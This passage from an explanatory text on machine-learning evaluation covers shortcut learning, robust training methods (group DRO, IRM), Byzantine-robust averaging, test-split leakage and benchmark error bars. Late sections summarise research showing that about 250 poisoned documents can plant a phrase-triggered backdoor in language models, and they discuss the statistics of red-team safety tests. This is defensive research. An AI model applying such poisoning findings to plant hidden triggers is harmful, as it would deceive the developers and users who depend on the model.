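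Individual writers can also be sources. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied data sets written by paid online workers. In OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions. Models were 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate on questions by small groups of writers missing from the training data than on random questions. In MultiNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, the difference was at most 5 points, and accuracy was sometimes higher on the new writers' examples.

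### Should any single word predict the label?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in tasks that require understanding language, every label should be equally likely given any single feature, such as the presence of one word. It calls such tasks competency problems. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so judges the whole sentence. By this strict standard, any correlation between a single word and the label is an artifact of how people collected the data.

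Their model of biased collection starts with balanced data. Whenever someone comes across "amazing" in a negative example, they discard that example with probability r. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive examples becomes

1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, this is two thirds. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged.

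To find artifacts, they compare p̂, the share of a word's n occurrences that have a given label, with the share p₀ expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

They applied this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so p₀ is one third. With about 28,000 words to test and a 1% chance of any false alarm, z has to exceed roughly 5. A word that accompanies "contradiction" 36% of the time has a z of 1.8 after 1,000 occurrences but 5.7 after 10,000, so the test detects more artifacts in larger data sets.

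The test found a very large number of artifacts, many more than did earlier methods that looked only for extreme words such as "nobody". But it treats occurrences as independent, even though each worker wrote many sentences. If the design effect were 5.9, as in the shop's reviews, a z of 5.7 would fall to 2.3, so some of the milder artifacts may reflect the habits of a few workers.

Models learn these correlations. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and tested it on single words. On average, the probability it assigned to "contradiction" was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

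Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can be informative without being unreliable. He considers sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", in which the verb may be negated. If most reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" wouldn't change the label, and "pizza" may not predict a positive label on another site, where reviewers may dislike pizza. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" would change the label, and "delicious" would stop predicting a positive label only if its meaning changed or people negated it much more often.

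Gardner's standard is also nearly impossible to meet. If reviewers negate 10% of sentences, positive and negative alike, then "delicious" appears with a positive label 90% of the time. It becomes uninformative only if they negate half of all sentences. Even then, the label depends on the word, because swapping it for "greasy" reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify harmful correlations. Someone also has to know which changes to a text should leave its label unchanged.

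*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many misleading words do affect the label. For example, a model shouldn't treat "not" as proof of contradiction, but it can't ignore the word either.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews, but they want to remove such cues from tests of understanding. Eisenstein's distinction is more helpful for a shop that plans to use its classifier elsewhere. The statistical test can list suspicious words, but a person has to decide which are shortcuts.

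### Training for the worst group

Once someone has identified a shortcut, they can train against it. Group DRO, the method that did not help with the Amazon reviewers, chooses the model h that minimizes

the largest of L₁(h), L₂(h), …, Lₖ(h)

where Lⱼ(h) is the error on group j. The result depends on how the groups are defined. In the example with three sites, taking the two training sites as groups doesn't help. The worst error of the "cheap" rule is 20%, and that of the "recommend" rule is 25%, so the method still chooses "cheap". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make this objection to worst-case training in general.

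The choice changes if reviews are grouped by both their label and whether they contain "cheap". The "cheap" rule misclassifies every satisfied review without that word, so the error in its worst group is 100%, while the "recommend" rule's is still 25%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined groups in this second way. They used MultiNLI, which has the same task as SNLI and in which words like "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. Crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of such words gave six groups. The smallest, in which the first sentence implies the second despite a negation, had 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, in three ways:

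| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO achieved this only with early stopping or, on two image tasks, a strong penalty on large weights. Otherwise, a large network fits nearly every training example in all groups, which leaves the method almost no error to correct.

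The method requires someone to name the shortcut in advance and record each training example's group. This may explain why it failed on the Amazon reviews, where the groups were individual reviewers and didn't separate cases where a shortcut works from cases where it fails.

### Predictors that are optimal in every source

Arjovsky and colleagues developed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to find shortcuts automatically. IRM searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training source. It minimizes the total error over the sources while requiring that a single classifier based on those features be the best possible in every source.

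In the three-site example, a review containing "cheap" comes from a satisfied customer 80% of the time on the grocery site and 90% of the time on the furniture site, so no single estimate is best for both. For "recommend", the figure is 75% on both sites, so only "recommend" meets the condition.

Because the exact condition is hard to enforce, the practical version of IRM adds a penalty. For a model f that outputs a score, it minimizes the sum over all sources e of

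Lₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Lₑ(w × f) at w = 1)²

The slope measures whether multiplying all scores by a number w slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in source e. If it would, f isn't optimal there. When the score is the logarithm of the odds, the best score for "cheap" is ln 4 = 1.39 on the grocery site and ln 9 = 2.20 on the furniture site. Pooled training gives about 1.73, which is too high for one site and too low for the other, so neither slope is zero. For "recommend", a score of ln 3 = 1.10 makes both slopes zero.

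Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, using the same percentages as in the three-site example. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Its colour, red or green, agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test source.

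| Method | Accuracy in the training sources | Accuracy in the test source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM had to lose almost 17 points in the training sources to gain 50 in the test source. It could detect the shortcut only because colour agreed with the label at different rates in the two training sources. If the rate had been 85% in both, colour would have looked as stable as shape.

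Arjovsky and colleagues have a guarantee for linear models but not for neural networks, and the number of sources it requires grows with the number of parameters in the feature extractor. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another version of the coloured digits, although a model given only grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports further failures, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape was the unstable one.

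### Collecting counterexamples

A third remedy is to edit a few words in existing examples and label the results again. Gardner and colleagues show that this removes the correlation between a word and the label from the edited examples only if the edits change the label half the time. Their result relies on strong independence assumptions and leaves aside edits that add or remove every word.

Two sets of edits fit this rule. In BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, the label changed in 43% of the edits in which a typical word occurred, and almost all artifacts disappeared from the edited questions. In IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many artifacts as the originals. An editor who makes a positive review negative will often replace "amazing" with "awful", which predicts the label just as well.

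Gardner and colleagues regard the rule as a guideline, since human editors don't choose words independently. Removing artifacts doesn't guarantee a better model either. They cite a 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman, which found that adding edited examples to SNLI did not improve generalization.

### When ordinary training did as well

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for generalizing to new sources, often using different data, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight of these specialized methods, including group DRO and IRM, on seven collections of images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one source at a time, tried 20 settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best methods.

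It also beat the best published results on four of the collections by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. That comparison is less informative because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz often used larger networks than earlier researchers.

They also pointed out that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. In the three-site example, "cheap" gives correct predictions more often at the two training sites, so someone who picks λ by accuracy on new reviews from those sites will set it to zero, which makes IRM the same as ordinary training.

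*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that specialized methods disappoint because their penalties raise the ordinary training error. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising that error. This makes sense if several models fit the training data equally well and some generalize better. It can't help with the coloured digits, where avoiding the shortcut requires accepting more training errors.

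IRM probably had little to correct in most of the seven collections. Apart from the coloured digits, they mainly test input shift, so the comparison provides little evidence about sources in which a strong shortcut reverses. In their 2025 survey, Liu and Cui add that methods like IRM can also fail because the data were divided into the wrong sources.

Large pretrained models have made some of these tests too easy. On photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, models trained in the ordinary way averaged 85.7% accuracy in 2020, compared with 98.6% for the large model that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025. The experiments had different designs, but so few remaining errors leave little room to measure whether a specialized method helps.

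Pretraining doesn't rule out shortcuts in text. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested a BERT model that had been pretrained on a large amount of text and then trained further on MultiNLI. The model did very poorly on sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, such as "the cook thanked the waiter" and "the waiter thanked the cook". Current models are far larger and were trained on far more varied text, including plenty in which "cheap" is a complaint. That should make them less dependent on patterns specific to one site, but further training on a narrow set of sources could still teach them a shortcut, as it did with BERT.

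## When some contributors supply bad data

The hospitals, websites and reviewers in these examples differ, but they all supplied honest data. A shop's reviews may also include fakes by a competitor, and web text includes spam and propaganda. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that heterogeneity makes the people who supply such data hard to find. If every honest customer gave a kettle four or five stars, a one-star review would stand out. But honest customers disagree about kettles, as writers do about tennis players, so a one-star review may come from a competitor or a disappointed customer.

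Methods that discard unusual contributions assume that honest contributions lie close together. But when contributors' data differ strongly, honest contributions may already look like outliers, as Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*.

### Training as averaging

Most large models learn by gradient descent. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each step, the program moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each contributor's data, so its gradient is proportional to the average of the contributors' gradients. Bad data affect the model by changing this average.

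El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that secure learning is at least as hard as estimating a mean when some contributors report false values. Suppose each contributor supplies a vector, and the loss on their data is the squared distance between that vector and the model's parameters. The parameters with the lowest total loss are then the mean of the vectors. A method that works for every learning problem must therefore be able to estimate this mean even when some of the vectors are false. Some learning problems may still be easier than others because they have structure that helps.

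*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that a single contributor who can send any vector can corrupt a plain average arbitrarily. If four honest contributors report 9, 10, 10 and 11 and a fifth reports 1,000, the average jumps from 10 to 208, while the median stays at 10.

People who contribute text can't choose their gradients freely, because the gradients must come from actual documents. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain linear and logistic regression problems, bad data can do about as much harm as freely chosen gradients. The proof assumes a convex (roughly bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have.

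### The error that no method can avoid

Suppose N contributors each supply a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them, fewer than half, are bad. The task is to estimate the mean of the honest vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that no method can guarantee an error below

f Δ/(N − f)

For the proof, pick any direction and suppose that N − f contributors report −Δ along it, while the other f report +Δ. Two scenarios fit these reports:

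- The f contributors who report +Δ are bad. The honest mean is then −Δ.
- Of those who report −Δ, f are bad. The honest contributors are then the other N − 2f who report −Δ and the f who report +Δ, so the honest mean is −Δ + 2fΔ/(N − f).

A method that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both scenarios. The correct answers differ by 2fΔ/(N − f), so the method's error is at least fΔ/(N − f) in at least one scenario.

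If 10 of the shop's 200 writers post fakes, the unavoidable error is 10/190 of Δ, or about 5.3%. More reviews from the same people wouldn't reduce this percentage, because the proof doesn't rely on sampling error. The error remains because the method cannot distinguish honest writers from dishonest ones.

### A squared error of a million

El-Mhamdi and colleagues take this as evidence that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. For example, they write that if one contributor in a thousand supplies bad data and the model has 10^12 parameters, the squared error cannot be made smaller than 10^6.

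That number depends on their assumption that Δ grows as the square root of the parameter count, as it does if a typical entry of each vector is about 1 in size. With a trillion parameters, Δ is then 10^6, and the formula gives an error of 10^6/999, or about 1,000, so the squared error is indeed about 10^6. But the error is only 0.1% of the radius, Δ. With a million parameters, Δ would be 1,000 and the error about 1, which is again 0.1%. The parameter count doesn't appear in the theorem, and the proof puts all the vectors on a single line.

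The simple method of discarding every vector longer than Δ and averaging the rest comes close to the limit. The bad vectors that remain have a mean at most 2Δ from the honest mean, and they make up at most f/N of the vectors averaged, so the error is at most 2fΔ/N.

| Share of bad contributors | Unavoidable error, as a share of Δ | Largest error of the simple method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
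| 1% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| One third | 50% | 67% |

The method requires knowing Δ, but its worst error is less than twice the unavoidable error, for any number of parameters. The theorem is therefore alarming only if many contributors supply bad data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think many do. They call a rate of one in a thousand extremely optimistic and note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

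An error of 0.1% of Δ can still matter. Gradients from honest contributors partly cancel when averaged, and near the end of training their mean approaches zero even though individual gradients may remain large. A small error that always points the same way can then change the parameters that training converges to. The theorem shows that some such error is unavoidable in the worst case, but not how much it would change the finished model's answers, which depends on how sensitive those answers are to the parameters.

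### From parameters to behaviour

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how a model's predictions on clean text get worse as the share ε of bad training text grows. If the loss is a smooth function with a well-defined minimum, a small ε moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean text rises only in proportion to ε², because it is flat at its minimum. Reducing the bad share from 1% to 0.1% would then make this rise a hundred times smaller.

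Language models trained on partly corrupted text behaved differently. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε, but with a fractional exponent, which smooth theory cannot produce. The exponent also changed with the model's size and the length of training.

Halder and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which each example carries information about only one feature. If every feature has many clean examples, the bad ones shift all the features slightly. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a single bad one can outweigh them, so a small share of the features ends up badly wrong while the rest are unaffected. They say that applying their theory to real language models requires hypotheses that nobody has yet established.

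In text data, many features appear in only a few examples. Ten fake reviews among a shop's 10,000 are 0.1% of the data. They would hardly change the weight a model gives to "excellent" if 2,000 reviews contain it, but they could easily outweigh the honest uses of a word that appears in only three honest reviews.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that very small shares of bad data can affect language models too. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tested how many bad documents it takes to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.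 Without the phrase, the models behaved normally.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grow. Adding clean text probably doesn't weaken an attack that relies on a rare phrase, because clean text contains almost no examples of that phrase.

If we treat the share of tokens as a share of contributors, the lower bound for this case is only 0.00016% of Δ. The size of the error in the mean is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, since a squared error of a million may do little harm and an error this small relative to Δ may be enough to create a backdoor.

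The main experiments used a simple, low-stakes backdoor that only made the models produce nonsense. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that when developers train an existing model further, adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of a fixed set of bad ones.

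### When honest contributors agree

Bad contributors are much easier to withstand when the data is homogeneous. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite several proofs that learning can withstand them if most contributors are honest, the honest contributors' examples are i.i.d. and each supplies enough of them. The honest gradients then differ only by chance, and the differences shrink in proportion to 1/√m when each contributor supplies m examples. The gradients therefore all lie within a small distance of a common centre. This distance replaces Δ in the lower bound, so the unavoidable error is also small.

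One way to find the centre is to take the median of the five reports. It stays within the range of the honest reports, 9 to 11, whatever the fifth contributor sends.

Suppose the honest contributors report 0, 0, 20 and 20, which also have a mean of 10, and the bad one reports 20. The median of all five reports is 20, an error of 10, while the plain average is 12, an error of only 2. When honest contributors disagree this much, one false report that looks like an honest one can determine whether the median is the low value or the high one.

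### Robust averaging in distributed training

This problem arises in distributed training, where many computers, such as phones or hospital servers, compute gradients from their own data and send them to a central server. The server can limit the influence of bad contributors by using a robust average, such as the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each gradient entry before averaging.

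Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how well distributed training can do when some contributors are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything. A robust average has a number κ such that its squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. If b of n contributors are bad, κ is at least b/(n − 2b). Two numbers, G and B, describe the heterogeneity. The average squared distance is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the mean of the honest gradients.

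At a perfect solution, the mean gradient of the honest contributors would be zero. With a robust average, training is only guaranteed to bring its squared length down to about

κG²/(1 − κB²)

Longer training doesn't lower this floor. Ruan and colleagues prove that, for any κ and heterogeneity with κB² below 1, some learning problem and robust average produce an error at least this large, up to a constant. With 4 bad contributors out of 17, κ is at least 4/9, so the guarantee requires B² below 9/4. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, several robust averages achieve the lowest possible error for a given heterogeneity and share of bad contributors.

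Gradients from honest computers also differ because each computer usually estimates its gradient from a small random batch of examples. This noise raises the error floor. Momentum, in which each computer sends a running average of its recent gradients, removes the noise's contribution to the floor. It cannot remove the contribution from differences between the data sets, because these don't average out over time.

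Ruan and colleagues tested four robust averages on images, using 17 computers, 4 of them bad. Momentum improved the results against every attack they tried, but accuracy stayed below that of a plain average over the honest computers alone. When the data differed strongly between computers, robust averages did worse than plain averaging even with no bad computers. A rule that gives less weight to unusual contributions also gives less weight to honest minorities, such as the professional cooks among the shop's customers.

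Plain averaging can be a better choice than robust aggregation even when some contributors supply bad data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied contributors who follow the training procedure but have wrong labels, such as spam marked as legitimate email. Wrong labels can shift a gradient by only a limited amount. If the honest contributors' data differ enough from one another, the squared error of a plain average is proportional to δ², where δ is the share of bad contributors, and no method that treats all contributors alike can improve on that rate. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of contributors are bad and 25 when 40% are.

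In experiments with images of handwritten digits, one of ten computers had wrong labels. When all the computers had similar images, a simple classifier was less accurate when trained with plain averaging than with robust averages. But plain averaging was the most accurate when each computer held a different digit, though the bad labels still reduced its accuracy.

Like contributors with wrong labels, people who write web text can't send arbitrary gradients. But Peng and colleagues measured overall accuracy on small image collections. A backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a plain average that does well by that measure may offer no protection against one.

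## Why ordinary tests miss these failures

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. If the shop sets aside a fifth of its 10,000 reviews, each of the 200 writers will have about 40 reviews in the training set and 10 in the test set. The test score is then a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy on more reviews by the same people, from the same sites and months, but its accuracy on other people's reviews can be much lower.

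A model that relies on a shortcut passes such a test too. If "verified" reveals in the training set that a review came from the website, it does the same in the test set. Copied reviews make the test even less reliable. If every review has one copy in the file, the copy of a test review has an 80% chance of being in the training set. With two copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 96%.

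### What each kind of split measures

Other ways of dividing the data answer other questions:

| Split | Test set | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Reviews picked at random | Accuracy on more reviews by the same writers, from the same sites and period |
| Grouped | All reviews by some of the writers, or from some of the sites | Accuracy on new writers, or new sites |
| Time-based | The most recent reviews | Accuracy on reviews written after training |
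| Adversarial | Reviews chosen to be unlike the training set | How far accuracy can fall on unusual reviews |

A random split is the right choice if the shop only wants to classify future reviews from its current customers, and those customers and their reviews don't change much. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed four decades of papers on testing language programs and concluded that no split is right for every purpose. A split also tests only for the differences it creates between the training and test sets. Splitting by date still leaves the same writers in both sets, so the test won't show whether the program fails on new writers. Splitting by writer has the same problem with months.

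How the data are split can change the result a great deal. The unreliable-news classifier did much worse when the test articles came from sites not in its training data. Tampu and colleagues divided three-dimensional eye scans either by slice or by patient. Neighbouring slices of one scan are nearly identical, so dividing by slice inflated accuracy by up to 30%.

Adversarial splits can be made without knowing which writer or site each example came from. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026), a software library for dividing data, turns each example into a vector and chooses test examples by where their vectors lie relative to the rest. One method groups similar examples and holds out whole groups, and another holds out the examples farthest from the average. On five text classification tasks, such splits lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points compared with a random split.

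They also trained two networks on a large collection of scanned pages. Holding out whole groups of similar-looking pages lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 66.3% for one network and from 94.9% to 80.0% for the other. They then used a split that guarantees each test page's nearest neighbour is in the training set. Accuracy differed from the random split by only 0.0 and 0.2 points, so for these networks the random split was already about as easy as one designed to be easy.

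A low score on an adversarial split doesn't predict the score in any particular use, because nobody will use the model on exactly that mix of data. An unfamiliar test set also isn't always harder. One method split sentences from film reviews so that the training set had mostly short sentences and the test set had mostly long ones. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy didn't fall at all, because it judged short and long sentences about equally well.

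### Leakage in published research

Random splits are only one source of inflated scores. In the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered 20 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, covering 17 fields from medicine to software engineering. Every review had found leakage, and together they listed 329 affected papers. The published version (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives a count of 294. Part of the difference may come from a radiology review, for which the preprint counted all 62 papers as affected and a later list counted only 16.

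That list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals don't measure how common leakage is across science, because they come from fields where someone looked for it. They probably undercount the bad papers in those fields, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

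Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Reporting the error on the training reviews |
| Preparing training and test data together | Copying examples of a rare class before the split, so that copies land on both sides |
| Selecting features on all the data | Choosing the 100 best words before cross-validation |
| Duplicates | The same review in the training set and the test set |
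| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Temporal leakage | Training on this year's reviews and testing on last year's |
| Dependence between training and test examples | Images of the same patient on both sides |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a study on diagnosing autism |

This is a broad use of the word, because leaving out borderline cases gives the model no information about the test data. But it still inflates the score by making the test easier than the task the researchers claim to have solved.

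Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four papers on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. All four had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly, for instance by treating the training and test data together, and the fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of the four. The errors were in the data and code, so readers could not have found them from the papers alone.

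### A benchmark with copies in the test set

The scanned pages in Larson and Shah's experiment come from RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting documents by type. Its 400,000 pages all come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and are sorted into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

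Suppose a model classifies 90% of new pages correctly and remembers the label of every page it has seen. It would score 100% on the 35.2% of test pages that are copies of training pages and 90% on the rest, or 93.5% overall, so the copies would add 3.5 points. Published improvements are often much smaller. For example, two successive versions of LayoutLM, a leading model, differ by 0.19 points.

Larson and Leach also estimate that 10.5% of the labels are wrong, which makes the record of 98.8% suspicious. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, a model that classified every page correctly would score only 89.5%. To score 98.8%, a model would have to reproduce about nine in ten of the wrong labels. Copies that carry the same wrong label can help it do this, as can consistent labelling mistakes.

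Models can also use the identification codes that lawyers' offices stamped on documents, which appear on 92% of the pages. A classifier that saw only features of these codes was right 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing among 16 equally common categories. One of the best models lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes.

Among these defects, copies and codes raise the score, while wrong labels lower it for a model that has learned the task. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. A flawed test can therefore produce scores that are too low as well as too high, and the error in the final score can't be inferred from the size of one defect.

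The corrected benchmark still covers a single industry. On documents from other sources, models that use only the image of a page lost up to 28 points, while models that use the text lost 3 or 4. Most researchers would not have noticed these drops, because 29 of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach examined tested document classification only on pages from the tobacco archive.

### Retraining on false labels

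Sometimes researchers have no second source of data to test on. Biologists may photograph thousands of bacteria, but grow them all from a handful of strains. Every image from one strain has the same label, such as "resistant to the antibiotic". *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) proposes a check for such data. The check shuffles the labels among the strains, trains and tests a new model on the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times.

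If models trained on false labels do as well as the original model, the original accuracy is no evidence that resistance is visible in the images. The reason is the same as in the experiment with shuffled news sites. After a random split, a model can recognize each strain and memorize its label, whether or not the label is correct.

Wadduwage and colleagues express the result as a p-value, the share of all possible labellings, including the true one, on which a model does at least as well as it does on the true labels. They first tried the check on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, which is an arbitrary division. A small network classified 98.5% of the digits correctly, but it did at least as well on 91% of the 252 ways to divide the ten digits into two equal classes, so the p-value was 0.91.

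They then tested whether laser measurements can distinguish *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria that resist the antibiotic methicillin from those that don't. Three models had accuracies between 70% and 80%, but their p-values were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

The check doesn't support Wadduwage and colleagues' conclusion that the measurements contain no sign of resistance. The data came from two resistant strains and three others, and there are only ten ways to choose two strains out of five, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however clear the sign is. A high p-value can also mean that the model was too weak. On another task with 6,435 possible labellings, a simple network had an accuracy of 75.0% and a p-value of 0.105, while a better one had 77.8% and 0.001 on the same data. The check can show that a high accuracy proves little, but showing that there is no sign of resistance would take more strains.

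### Error bars for clustered questions

Even a test on the right kind of examples gives an uncertain result. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited number of similar questions. The ordinary formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. This assumes the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage.

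Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for grouped data. Let sᵢ be the score on question i, s̄ the average score and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the error grows. Like the design effect, the formula accounts for correlation within clusters, but it estimates that correlation from the scores instead of assuming a value for ρ.

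Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the errors, which gives the effective sample size:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
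| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Suppose one model leads another by 2 points on DROP, and both have these standard errors. If we treat the two scores as independent, the lead is 3.2 standard errors by the ordinary formula, which looks conclusive, but only 1.1 with clustered errors, which could easily be chance.

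Comparing the models question by question makes the estimated difference somewhat more precise, because models tend to miss the same questions and that shared difficulty cancels out. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference falls by about 30%, and the 2-point lead becomes 1.5 standard errors, which is still weak evidence.

### When the test is small

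Calculating a 95% interval from a standard error relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. A model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were known to be 100%.

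For independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a range from about 84% to 100%.

Clustered standard errors had the same problem in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which accuracy varies by passage, with each passage's accuracy drawn from a distribution around the overall one. They try many combinations of overall accuracy and spread between passages, and weight each by how well it predicts the number of correct answers per passage. Of the methods they compared on clustered questions, only this one produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every test size.

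The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they simulated the scores from the same model that it assumes. When they tried other assumptions for some of their methods, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. They don't dispute Miller's approach for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For clustered data, the number of clusters matters at least as much as the number of questions. KinyaMed's nine test sentences are too few for any normal approximation, however many rows those sentences produced.

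### Safety tests built from a few templates

Small numbers of clusters are a particular concern in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording to produce hundreds of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and an assumed correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

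If none of 520 independent prompts provokes a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the prompts come from about 21 templates, the effective sample size is about 150, and the same formula gives a limit of 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, for the same reason that the shop couldn't put 1,700 into Hoeffding's bound. The recommended alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each template its own rate of harmful answers. With the same correlation, this model gives a limit of about 1.2%. If all prompts from a template always had the same outcome, the limit would be 13%.

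The limit also depends on what testers count. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users. All these limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test.

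### Memorized answers and faulty tests

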